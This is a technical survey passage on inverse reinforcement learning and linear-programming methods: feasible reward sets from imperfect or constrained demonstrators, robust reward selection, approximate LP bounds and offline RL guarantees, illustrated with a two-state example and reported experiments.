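In the θ example, staying in state 2 earns an unknown reward θ between 0 and 5. The return is 1 for "always stay" (A), θ/2 for "move once, then stay" (B), and 0 for "always move" (C). If B is optimal, θ is at least 2. If A's return is also known to be at most 0.5 below B's, then θ/2 − 1 ≤ 0.5, so θ is at most 3. Neither expert moves out of state 2, so the observer still learns nothing about how much return that move would lose.

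A weaker expert does not narrow the reward set further if it behaves exactly like the optimal expert, or if the stated limit on its suboptimality is so high that every policy meets it. Poiani and colleagues conclude that the set shrinks most when the weaker expert acts quite differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well.

B is optimal in the original environment for every θ from 2 to 5, so the upper limit on θ doesn't change which policy is best there, but it can in a new environment. Suppose an attempt to leave state 1 now succeeds only half the time. Trying until it works and then staying in state 2 has a normalised return of θ/3, which is better than staying in state 1 only if θ is above 3. An observer who has watched both experts therefore knows that staying in state 1 is best, while one who has watched only B doesn't.

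### When no demonstrator is known to be optimal

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They assume K demonstrators with known occupancy measures d₁, …, d_K, each with a declared limit εₖ on its regret. A reward is feasible if some v satisfies

Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k.

One v is enough for all these inequalities because the optimal values under r give the lowest upper bound on the return, and that bound doesn't depend on the demonstrator. Each new demonstrator therefore adds one inequality and no unknowns. Setting K = 1 and ε₁ = 0 recovers the earlier condition for a single optimal expert.

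Suppose A and B are each declared to be at most 0.5 suboptimal. A's limit gives θ ≤ 3, as before. B's regret is 1 − θ/2 when θ is below 2, so its limit gives θ ≥ 1. The remaining rewards have θ in [1,3].

| Information | Remaining θ | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 5 | 0.6 |
| A is at most 0.5 suboptimal | 0 to 3 | 0.333 |
| B is at most 0.5 suboptimal | 1 to 5 | 0.375 |
| Both | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

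With both limits, the equal mixture of A and B has regret 0.25 at θ = 1 and at θ = 3, and no policy has lower regret at both. At every θ, one of the two demonstrators is optimal, but the observer doesn't have to know which.

#### A declared limit that is too small

The method assumes that no declared limit rules out the true reward. If the true θ is 4, A has a regret of 1, so declaring a limit of 0.5 removes the true reward from the set. The policy chosen for [1,3], the equal mixture, then has a regret of 0.5, twice the calculated maximum.

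This error does not show up in the calculation. The value θ = 2 remains feasible whatever limits someone declares for A and B, because both policies are optimal there. More generally, Kim and colleagues' normalisation allows a constant reward, which satisfies every constraint, so the feasible set is never empty, however wrong the limits are. A contradiction can appear only if other information excludes the constant reward.

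A limit that is too large is safer than one that is too small, since it only leaves the reward set bigger than necessary. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and lowering them gradually while watching performance on held-out data. They list the need for these limits as a limitation of the method.

### When another demonstrator narrows the set

Adding a constraint can never enlarge the set. It removes at least one reward exactly when the declared limit ε′ of the new demonstrator d′ satisfies

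ε′ < max over r in the current set of the regret of d′ under r.

The right side is the worst-case regret of d′ over the current set. After A's constraint, for example, θ is between 0 and 3, and B's worst-case regret is 1, at θ = 0, so any limit below 1 on B's regret narrows the set.

Worst-case regret is hard to compute in general, so Kim and colleagues also give a condition that needs only counting. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used, and let α be the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if

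ε′ < α/|Z|.

This follows from the reward that equals 1/|Z| on each pair in Z and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is in the current set. The new demonstrator loses α/|Z| under it, so a declared limit below α/|Z| excludes it.

Suppose A and B have used three of the four pairs in the two-state example. C then spends 1/3 of its time on the fourth pair, moving out of state 2, so any declared limit below 1/9 narrows the set. The 1/9 applies to rewards that sum to 1, not to the scale of the θ example. The test becomes very strict when there are many pairs. If earlier demonstrators have used 1,000 pairs, the limit must be below 0.001 even for a demonstrator who uses only new pairs. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so the set may still shrink when the test fails.

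### How close the remaining set is to the right one

Let d* be the occupancy measure of the optimal policy under the true reward. Kim and colleagues judge the feasible set by what they call the gap, the worst-case regret of d* across the rewards in the set. If the gap is zero, d* is optimal under every reward in the set.

Their first guarantee is useful when the demonstrators come close to the optimal behaviour. Take any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, d = Σ λₖdₖ, and the same average of their limits, ε = Σ λₖεₖ. Then

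gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the norm adds up the absolute differences over all pairs. Regret is linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed reward, so d has a regret of at most ε under every feasible reward. Replacing d with d* changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, because no single reward exceeds 1. One can choose the weights that make the bound smallest, and an average of several demonstrators may be closer to d* than any one of them.

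The other guarantee depends on coverage. It says that the gap is at most δ if the demonstrators can expose every reward r̃ under which d* has a regret above δ. To expose r̃, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, such that

- the regret of dₖ under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, so its constraint has little room left, and
- going from r′ to r̃ doesn't reduce the advantage of d* over dₖ, or (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) ≥ 0.

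The regret of dₖ under r̃ is the regret of d* under r̃, plus (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ), plus the regret of dₖ under r′. This sum is more than δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ, so demonstrator k's constraint excludes r̃. Kim and colleagues state the second condition with a strict inequality, but their proof needs only the version given here. The strict version fails for any reward that is positive only for actions d* never takes and zero elsewhere, since d* then has zero return and can't have a higher return than any demonstrator.

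These rewards also give a lower bound on the gap that holds for any number of demonstrators. If a reward is positive for one state-action pair and zero elsewhere, and d* never uses that pair, then no demonstrator has a higher regret than d* under this reward. Mixing it with the constant reward can reduce the regret of d* to the smallest declared limit. Every demonstrator then meets its own limit, so the mixture is in the feasible set. The gap is therefore at least the smallest declared limit, provided some policy can spend at least that share of its time on the pair.

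Because of this floor, the gap can be small only if at least one demonstrator has a small limit. If the limits are correct, that demonstrator's return is close to the best possible, but no demonstrator's occupancy measure has to be close to d*. Kim and colleagues describe the coverage guarantee as requiring no near-optimal demonstrator, which holds for occupancy measures but not for returns when the gap is small.

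### Selecting one reward

Many applications need a single reward. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This avoids the constant reward, under which the difference is zero. With C as the baseline in the θ example, the difference is 1/2 + θ/4, so maximising it gives θ = 3, the largest value left, for which the optimal policy is B. If the true θ is 1, B loses 0.5, twice the maximum loss of the minimax regret policy.

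They also propose two sets of extra constraints. The first uses known margins by which some demonstrators beat others. These margins add up along a chain, so if one demonstrator beats a second by 0.1 and the second beats a third by 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 under every remaining reward. The second set requires a loss of at least δ for every state-action pair that no demonstrator used. Any policy then has a regret of at least δ times the share of time it spends on such pairs, minus the smallest declared limit. This is risky if the demonstrators have missed a good option. For example, if only A has been observed, with a limit of 0.5, any δ above 0.5 excludes every reward that makes B optimal.

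### Where maximum-entropy and ranking methods fail

The usual way to learn from imperfect demonstrators is to model their mistakes. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrators choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly they prefer better actions. The method then looks for the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which this method fails badly even though their own bound is close to zero.

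In one example, a single state has two actions, and the first is better. One demonstrator picks the first action 99% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.01. Three others always pick the second and have a limit of 1. With β = 1 for everyone, the three poor demonstrators outweigh the good one. The most likely reward is then 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the first action appears to have a regret of 1. Giving the poor demonstrators a lower β helps, but at any positive β, a large enough number of them will still outweigh the good one. In the feasible set, a limit of 1 imposes no constraint, and the good demonstrator's limit allows the second action to be better by at most about 0.01.

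Ranking methods such as T-REX and D-REX fit the reward to comparisons between demonstrations. They assume that the larger the difference in return between two demonstrations, the more often the one with the higher return is ranked first. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions, of which the first is best. One demonstrator always picks action 1, two pick action 2 in 95% of cases and action 1 in the rest, and one always picks action 3. The data contain three comparisons, which rank each of the other demonstrators above the one who picks action 3. All three are correct, but in two of them the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly picks action 2, so the most likely reward function gives all its reward to action 2.

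This case depends on the data never comparing the optimal demonstrator with the two who prefer action 2. If the data also ranked it above them, the method would give all the reward to action 1. The example therefore shows that correct but incomplete rankings can lead the method to a wrong reward, which is a weaker criticism than the one the maximum-entropy case supports.

### Tests in a grid and with a language model

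Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent from one cell to another. The agent can move in four directions or choose to enter a portal. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal acts as if it weren't there. In one series, demonstrator k knows k portals, so each demonstrator is better than the last and the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, so later demonstrators are no better than earlier ones, but together they know all 20.

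Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, with ε = 0.1 and β = 1. The table gives the regret (ideally zero) of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
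| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more impressive because the feasible-set method combines 20 fragments of knowledge, while maximum entropy hardly improves. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation of the coverage guarantee, but the selection rule must account for part of the result. With all limits at 0.1, the worst reward in the feasible set has a gap of at least 0.1. The measured values are below that, and they describe only the one reward that the method selected.

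The counting test can't explain the improvement either, because the first demonstrator already uses far more than ten pairs, so α/|Z| is below 0.1 for every later demonstrator.

For larger problems, the method replaces the constraints with penalties and trains a neural network. Kim and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required a chain of one to five tool calls. The five tools were add, subtract, multiply, divide and power. Each of the five demonstrators knew only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The network learned the advantage of each step, which is the negative of the loss ℓ, so it didn't need separate models of reward and state values.

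They then measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, over ten runs on 200 validation tasks. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3% across the different numbers of demonstrators, worse than the 50% that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown". On any given line, one of the five demonstrators writes the right tool and the other four write "unknown". Subtracting the baseline leaves a weight of +1/5 on the right tool and −1/5 on "unknown", so the selection rule favours the right tool even before any limit on regret applies. The test also scores only prepared answers. Kim and colleagues didn't train a model on the learned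 reward, because doing so would have made the measurement less clear.

### Experts who obey safety limits

An expert may be obeying a constraint that the observer doesn't know about. For example, the decision maker described earlier may spend at most a quarter of the discounted time in state 2. The best policy within this limit is the equal mixture of A and B whenever θ ≥ 2, since raising θ further only increases the reward lost to the limit. An observer who sees this mixture and knows the limit can therefore infer only that θ ≥ 2. An observer who doesn't know the limit takes the mixture to be optimal without it, infers that A and B are equally good, and wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 2.

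Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general formula for the rewards that fit such an expert. Without a bonus for randomness, they are the sums of

- any potential shaping term,
- any nonnegative multiples of the costs whose limits the expert has reached, and
- any penalties on state-action pairs the expert never uses.

A safety limit that the expert doesn't reach adds no term to the formula. If the expert's objective includes a bonus, the formula also contains the bonus's gradient. An entropy bonus makes the expert use every action, which removes the penalties on unused actions, but the multiples of the costs remain. Safety limits therefore leave ambiguity beyond potential shaping, even when the reward would otherwise be identifiable.

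One example has a single state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the expert would choose the better action about 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%. Someone who sees the 75% and ignores the constraint would infer that the rewards differ by about 1.1 instead of 2. Once the constraint is taken into account, the 75% shows only that the difference is at least 1.1.

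Ignoring the limit amounts to learning the true reward minus a penalty on the restricted quantity. In the two-state example with θ = 3, the penalty is 1 per unit of time in state 2, which gives the reward (1, 0, 2, −1). This reward explains the expert's behaviour as long as the limit is in place. If the limit is lifted, the best policy under the true reward is B, which returns 1.5, while A returns only 1. A and B have the same return under the learned reward, so someone relying on it could choose A.

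One could also treat the restricted expert as an imperfect demonstrator. At θ = 3, the mixture has a regret of 0.25 relative to the best unrestricted policy. Assuming that its regret is at most 0.25 leaves θ between 1 and 3, which includes the true value, while assuming zero regret excludes the true value.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that prior knowledge of the reward's form can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no nonzero reward of that form is a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. With an entropy bonus, the expert's behaviour then determines the reward exactly. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix. Abbeel and Ng's region features violate this condition because they can form a constant reward.

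### Watching the expert in other environments

An observer can also narrow the reward set by watching the expert in a different environment. In the θ example, suppose an attempt to leave state 1 succeeds with probability q. An optimal expert who starts there tries to leave only if θ is at least 1 + 1/q, which is 2 when q = 1 and 3 when q = 1/2. An observer who can set q can therefore use the expert's choice to test whether θ is above any value from 2 upwards.

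*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers K experts who share a reward but act under different transition probabilities. Its algorithm searches for the reward that minimises the sum of their regrets. The paper proves that this search can use any efficient method for finding near-optimal policies under a given reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the observer choose the environments, subject to a budget, in order to find a reward that transfers to every environment in a given set. It assumes that the reward is linear in unknown parameters and that the expert maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus in whichever environment the observer picks.

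### Choosing robustly from what is left

When no more feedback is available, most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this does not show how large the resulting error could be. They describe each use of the reward by a loss L(r,x), the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward, and choose the x that minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

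If x is a policy and the loss is its regret, this is the minimax regret criterion. With θ between 1 and 3, it selects the equal mixture of A and B, and the uninformativeness is 0.25. The same feedback can be more or less adequate for another purpose, such as estimating how much better A is than B. The difference is 1 − θ/2, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0, which is off by at most 0.5. Picking θ = 3 from the set gives an estimate of −0.5, which could be off by as much as 1.

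This second problem is also much easier to solve than minimax regret. For two fixed policies, the difference in return is linear in the reward, so two convex programs can find its smallest and largest values over the feasible set. With Kim and colleagues' constraints, both are linear programs. The robust answer is the midpoint of the two values, and the largest possible error is half the distance between them. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for feedback made up of comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations with known limits on regret.

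In one simulated example, a person values three kinds of objects along a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much this person prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards give answers ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, which is off by 0.19. Its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64. Because the range of feasible answers includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which policy the person prefers.

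## Certificates from sampled data and in large problems, 2003 to 2026

Every proof so far has used the exact transition probabilities P, and nearly all have used a full list of the states. In practice, people often have to estimate P from records, and a problem may have too many states to list.

### When the transition probabilities are wrong

In the two-state example with its original reward, (1, 0, 3, 0), suppose that staying in state 1 fails half the time and leads to state 2, but the model leaves this out. Someone who trusts the model uses v = (3,6) to conclude that no policy earns more than 3/2 and that "always stay" has a regret of 1/2. In reality, "always stay" spends a third of its discounted time in state 2 and earns 2/3 + 3·1/3 = 5/3. It is the optimal policy, and the policy that seemed better by 1/2 earns 1/6 less.

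With the true probabilities, the Bellman inequality for staying in state 1 requires v(1) ≥ 1 + ½(½·3 + ½·6) = 3.25, but v(1) is only 3. Adding 1/2 to each entry of v repairs this violation of 1/4. The result, (3.5, 6.5), proves an upper bound of 1.75, slightly above the true optimum of 1.67.

If we don't know P but do know how far off the estimate can be, we can add a safety margin. Let η be half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true next-state probabilities, for whichever state-action pair has the largest sum. The average of v over next states is then off by at most η times the difference between v's largest and smallest entries. On the normalised scale, a margin of

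γη (max v − min v)

is therefore always enough. In the example this is ½·½·3 = 3/4. The inequality for staying in state 1 had a slack of 1/2, which absorbs part of the error and leaves the violation of 1/4.

Small errors matter a lot when γ is close to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the entries of v can differ by as much as 1/(1−γ), so the margin can reach γη/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01 that is 0.99, which makes the limit useless because no normalised return exceeds 1. Proofs that a policy is suboptimal under every candidate reward are also sensitive to small errors. The policy's return and its rival's can each be off by γη/(1−γ), so the rival's computed advantage has to exceed twice that amount. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, twice that amount is 0.198, so a computed least regret of 0.1 may not be enough to prove the policy suboptimal.

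### Describing the values with a few features

When there are too many states to treat each v(s) as a separate unknown, one can write v as a weighted sum of K chosen features of the state and solve the value program for the K weights. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed this in 1985. De Farias and Van Roy developed much of the theory in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2003) and tested the method on queueing networks.

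Any v that satisfies all the Bellman inequalities gives a value bound, because the proof doesn't depend on how v was chosen. Using few features only makes the bound looser. In the original example, with a single feature that equals 1 in both states, v has the form (k,k). The smallest feasible k is 6, which gives a bound of 3, twice the optimum. A feature that equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2 gives (3,6), which is exact. A feature that equals 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 gives no bound, because the inequality for staying in state 2 becomes 0 ≥ 3. Including a constant feature prevents this, since adding a large enough constant to v repairs any violated inequality.

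De Farias and Van Roy also bounded how far the limit from the restricted program can exceed the optimum. Suppose some combination of the features is within ε of the optimal value in every state. This combination violates the Bellman inequalities by at most (1+γ)ε, so the repair adds at most (1+γ)ε/(1−γ) to each entry. The repaired vector is then at most 2ε/(1−γ) above v*, so on the normalised scale the limit is at most 2ε above the optimum. In the example, the best constant is 4.5, with ε = 1.5, so the theorem allows an excess of 3, and the actual excess is 1.5. In a large problem, a single badly approximated state can make ε large, so they also proved a version that allows larger errors in states the process rarely reaches.

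The restricted program doesn't provide a rival, though, because its dual enforces only K weighted sums of the flow equations. With the constant feature alone, the dual requires only that d sum to 1, and its solution puts all the time in state 2, which no policy can do when starting in state 1.

A valid v can also lead to a poor policy. At v = (6,6), one-step lookahead in state 1 gives 1 + 3 for staying and 0 + 3 for moving, so the decision maker stays there forever, with a regret of 1/2. In general, the regret of the one-step lookahead policy is at most the average of v(s) − v*(s), weighted by the time that policy spends in each state. Those weights are hard to anticipate because they depend on a policy that is known only after solving the program.

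The program still has an inequality for every state-action pair. In a 2004 paper, De Farias and Van Roy proposed drawing a random sample of them. If the sample contains at least

(4/ε) (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ))

inequalities, then with probability 1−δ every v that satisfies the sample violates at most a fraction ε of all the inequalities, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them. For 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 58,000 are enough, however many states there are.

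But a single violated inequality can make the limit wrong. If the sample omits the inequality for staying in state 2, the constant feature gives v = (2,2) and a supposed limit of 1, below the true optimum of 3/2. Proving a limit from a sampled solution requires a bound on the largest violation over all state-action pairs. In 2003, Guestrin and colleagues showed how to find such a bound without listing the states when many variables describe the state and each directly affects only a few others.

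### Working from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't run new experiments. Let ρ(s,a) be the probability that a recorded transition starts with the pair (s,a). Offline linear programs replace d with the density ratio w(s,a) = d(s,a)/ρ(s,a), which is above 1 for pairs that the policy visits more often than the data do. The saddle-point expression from the two programs then becomes

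(1−γ)μ0·v + average over the data of w(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γv(s′) − v(s) ],

where s′ is the recorded next state. One can compute the average without estimating P.

The average is noisier when w is large, so these methods need the data to cover the relevant policies. A policy's coverage coefficient is the largest value of d(s,a)/ρ(s,a). Suppose the data in the two-state example have ρ = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0). "Move once, then stay" has d = (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), so its coefficient is 10. "Always move" uses a state-action pair that never appears in the data, so its coefficient is infinite.

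Early theory required a finite coefficient for every policy. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, point out that most real applications violate this requirement. They assume coverage of little more than one optimal policy, which the data in the example provide. But the data alone can't confirm this weaker assumption, since it concerns a policy the learner hasn't found yet. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, also assume that the learner knows an upper bound on the coefficient.

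#### Spurious saddle points

In large problems, v and w come from restricted families of functions, such as weighted sums of features or neural networks. Ko and colleagues show that the restricted problem can have spurious saddle points, which don't correspond to optimal policies, even if the families contain the correct answer.

The two-state example has one too. Let v be a multiple of (1,2), which includes the optimal values (3,6), and let d be any nonnegative vector. The restricted program now enforces only one combination of the flow equations,

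½d(1,stay) + d(2,stay) + (3/2)d(2,move) = ½.

Because the entry for moving out of state 1 has dropped out, the vector (0, 0, 1/2, 0) forms a saddle point with v = (3,6), just as the correct (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) does. Both have the optimal value of 3/2, but the first has only zeros for state 1, so the division formula gives 0/0 there. If the learner then picks an action by a coin toss, as in Ko and colleagues' version of the formula, its policy has regret 1/6.

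One remedy is regularisation, which selects a single solution by penalising large density ratios. Zhan and colleagues used it in 2022 to prove the first guarantee of this kind that needed neither full coverage nor very rich function families. The penalty doesn't help if the value functions are too restricted. In the example, it would select (0, 0, 1/2, 0) because its ratios are smaller. Their guarantee therefore also requires function families that contain the solution of the penalised problem, and data that cover that solution.

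Ozdaglar and colleagues add constraints instead. Their first method limits the sum of the absolute errors in the flow equations. For (0, 0, 1/2, 0), the errors are 1/2 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, so a limit below 3/4 excludes it. Measuring this sum requires a family of functions rich enough to represent the sign of the error in each state. Their second method puts a lower limit on the density ratios, which keeps the denominators in the division formula away from zero. It doesn't require such a family of functions.

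Ko and colleagues prove that every restricted saddle point is optimal if the family of value functions contains the action values of every policy under consideration. This is a much stronger requirement than containing the action values of the optimal policy.

| Method | Main requirements | Error after n samples is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, regularisation | Data cover the solution of the penalised problem | 1/n^(1/6) |
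| Ozdaglar and colleagues, limit on flow errors | Data cover an optimal policy; rich family of sign functions | 1/√n |
| Ozdaglar and colleagues, lower limit on ratios | Slightly stronger coverage | 1/(Gap·√n) |
| Ko and colleagues | Data cover an optimal policy; family contains the values of all policies | 1/√n, up to logarithms |

The "gap" is the smallest difference, over all states, between the values of the best and second-best actions. It is 1/2 in the example. The bound that uses the gap becomes weak when two actions are nearly tied, even though choosing the worse one would then reduce the value only slightly.

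Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data at the rate 1/√n and a million times as much at the rate 1/n^(1/6). When every state has its own unknown, Ozdaglar and colleagues' bound is √|S|/((1−γ)√n). Even at this faster rate, reaching an error of 0.1 with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99 would take about a billion samples by this bound, ignoring constants, logarithms and the coverage coefficient.

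Converting w back into a policy introduces further error. The division formula needs d = wρ, and ρ is often unknown. A common substitute fits a policy to the recorded actions, weighting each by w. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which this substitute is correct with unlimited data but picks the wrong policy with a constant probability on finite samples. Their algorithm treats the policy as one of the unknowns, so it needs no conversion. It also handles safety constraints, and its results on standard offline benchmarks were competitive with those of established methods.

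### Scoring a reward instead of estimating the whole set

Finite data also limit what an observer can infer about rewards from demonstrations. In their 2024 paper on large state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues proposed scoring each reward by the expert's regret under it, instead of sorting rewards into feasible and infeasible ones. A lower score means a more compatible reward. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extended the idea to imperfect experts and fixed datasets.

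In one example, an expert chooses a muffin over cake and soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's reward to 0 raises the score to 1. Neither reward is in the feasible set, but the first is a much smaller mistake. Swapping the rewards for cake and soup in the first leaves its score at 0.01, because the demonstration contains no information about which of them the expert prefers. A low score is weak evidence for a reward, because the score is a regret and so depends on the reward's scale.

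Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, works on problems with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between −1 and 1. It first explores the environment without using any reward, and collects enough data to estimate the best possible return under whichever reward someone supplies later. Given a reward, it then

- averages the total reward over the expert's recorded trajectories,
- estimates the highest possible return from the exploration data, and
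- accepts the reward if the difference between the two is below a threshold.

With probability 1−δ, the estimated scores of all rewards are simultaneously within ε of their true scores. A threshold of Δ + ε on the estimated score then accepts every reward whose true score is at most Δ, and every accepted reward has a true score of at most Δ + 2ε.

The number of exploration runs grows as H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the 2024 paper proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better over all rewards. Checking one reward takes far fewer demonstrations than checking all rewards. With H = 10, 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.5 (or 0.05 per step) and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough for a single reward fixed in advance, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average). Applying the inequality to every extreme reward at once, as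 Lazzati and colleagues do, raises the number to about 8.9 million.

If the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in k known features, the bounds depend on k, not on the number of states. The 2024 paper states that this assumption is too strong for many real applications, and it contains no experiments.

#### Why the feasible set needs more data

The same linearity assumption doesn't help with estimating the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with a one-step problem in which a process starts in one of |S| states. The first action earns an unknown reward θ between −1 and 1 in every state, and the second earns 0. If the expert always picks the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert picks the second action in one state and the first everywhere else, only θ = 0 fits. An observer who hasn't seen the expert act in every state can't tell these two cases apart,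 so estimating the set takes at least |S| observations. The score is much more stable, because if all starting states are equally likely and θ is positive, picking the second action in one state raises the expert's regret by only θ/|S|.

A similar result holds for experts with a known range of regret, but it is less worrying in practice. If the expert's regret may be anything up to 0.1 and there are 1,000 states, the two feasible sets are θ from −0.1 to 1 and θ from −0.1001 to 1. Telling them apart still takes 1,000 observations, but hardly anyone would need to. The severe result depends on assuming the expert is exactly optimal.

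#### When exploration is impossible

When the data are collected in advance, even an unlimited amount may not determine a reward's score. Suppose the only data in the two-state example come from "always stay", so it is unknown where moving leads. If it leads back to state 1, the expert is optimal under the reward (1, 0, 3, 0). If it leads to state 2, the expert's regret may be 1/2. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute a reward's best and worst scores over all transition probabilities that agree with the data, which here are 0 and 1/2. A reward is certainly in the feasible set if its worst score is zero, and certainly outside it if its best score is positive.

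The offline version of the algorithm computes both scores by assuming the most or least favourable next state for every state-action pair missing from the data. The amount of data it needs grows with 1/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the frequency of the rarest pair visited by the policy that collected the data. It doesn't extend to very large state spaces because it has to determine which individual pairs the data cover.

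### A linear program for rewards from expert data

The strong-duality test for whether a demonstrated policy is optimal also has an offline version. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, published it in 2024. From N recorded expert trajectories they estimate the expert's occupancy measure d̂(s,a) and the corresponding frequencies d̂(s,a,s′) of transitions. In one version of their program, a reward r with entries between −1 and 1 is feasible if some v satisfies

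d̂(s,a)v(s) − γ Σ d̂(s,a,s′)v(s′) ≥ d̂(s,a)r(s,a) for every pair (s,a), and

(1−γ)μ0·v + εₓ maxₛ|v(s)| − r·d̂ ≤ ε_g.

The first line is the Bellman inequality multiplied by the estimated frequency of the pair. In the second, ε_g is the permitted duality gap and εₓ allows for sampling error in the flow equations. The conditions are linear in r and v, apart from the maximum, which one extra unknown can replace. The estimated reward set is therefore a polytope that can be searched with a linear program. Another offline method, developed at the same time, penalises rarely visited pairs and produces a set that isn't convex.

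Their theorem compares the expert with every policy whose occupancy measure is at most B times the expert's. With high probability, the expert's regret relative to these policies is at most ε_g plus error terms, the largest of which is proportional to B√(|S||A|/N). For 80 state-action pairs, B = 10 and δ = 0.01, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 8.5 million trajectories by their formula. Another term, (1+B)γᴴ, comes from cutting the trajectories off after H steps. At γ = 0.99, the trajectories must last about 700 steps to reduce this term to 0.01.

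Kim, Zhang and colleagues also state that a large enough B makes the expert nearly optimal among all policies. That is too strong, because their definition sets the ratio to zero for any pair the expert never uses. Both sides of the first condition are then zero, so the pair imposes no constraint. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always stays and the data are unlimited. The reward (−1, 0, 0, 0) passes the test with v(1) = −2, yet the expert earns −1 and could earn 0 by moving. The guarantee holds only against policies that use only pairs the expert uses, and here the expert is the only such policy.

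They choose one reward from the set by maximising the expert's advantage over a poor policy, as in the method for several demonstrators. This avoids the outcome above, because it would select +1 for staying in state 1, but it assumes, without evidence from the data, that the other policy is worse.

Each human comparison of two trajectories adds a linear inequality, which requires the preferred trajectory's return to be no more than a stated allowance below the other's. The method doesn't assume a model of how people make mistakes. Kim and colleagues bound the chance that a new answer violates its inequality by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or about 4% for n = 1,000 answers and δ = 0.05. This bound is correct for a reward chosen before the answers arrive, but a reward fitted to the answers can violate new inequalities much more often if there are many more state-action pairs than answers, because most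 of its entries are then undetermined.

### Exact proofs, confidence bounds and estimates

Suppose an engineer knows everything about the two-state example except where staying in state 1 leads. Out of 200 recorded attempts to stay there, 90 ended in state 2. Using 0.45 as the probability in Bellman's equation gives an optimal return of 1.62. The true probability is 1/2, so this point estimate is slightly below the true optimum of 1.67 and isn't an upper bound on policies' returns.

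By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency is within 0.1 of the true probability in at least 96% of such samples. The margin γη(max v − min v) is then 0.14, which raises the limit to 1.76. This is a high-probability bound, which fails in at most 4% of samples. If the engineer knows from the design of the system that the probability is exactly 1/2, then v = (3.5, 6.5) is an exact certificate that no policy earns more than 1.75.

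An offline program's optimal return is a point estimate. The theorems behind these programs give high-probability bounds, but users can rarely compute them because the bounds leave out constants or depend on an unknown coverage coefficient. Approximate linear programming gives an exact certificate if the user knows P and has checked every inequality. With sampled inequalities, it gives only a high-probability statement about the fraction of inequalities that hold.

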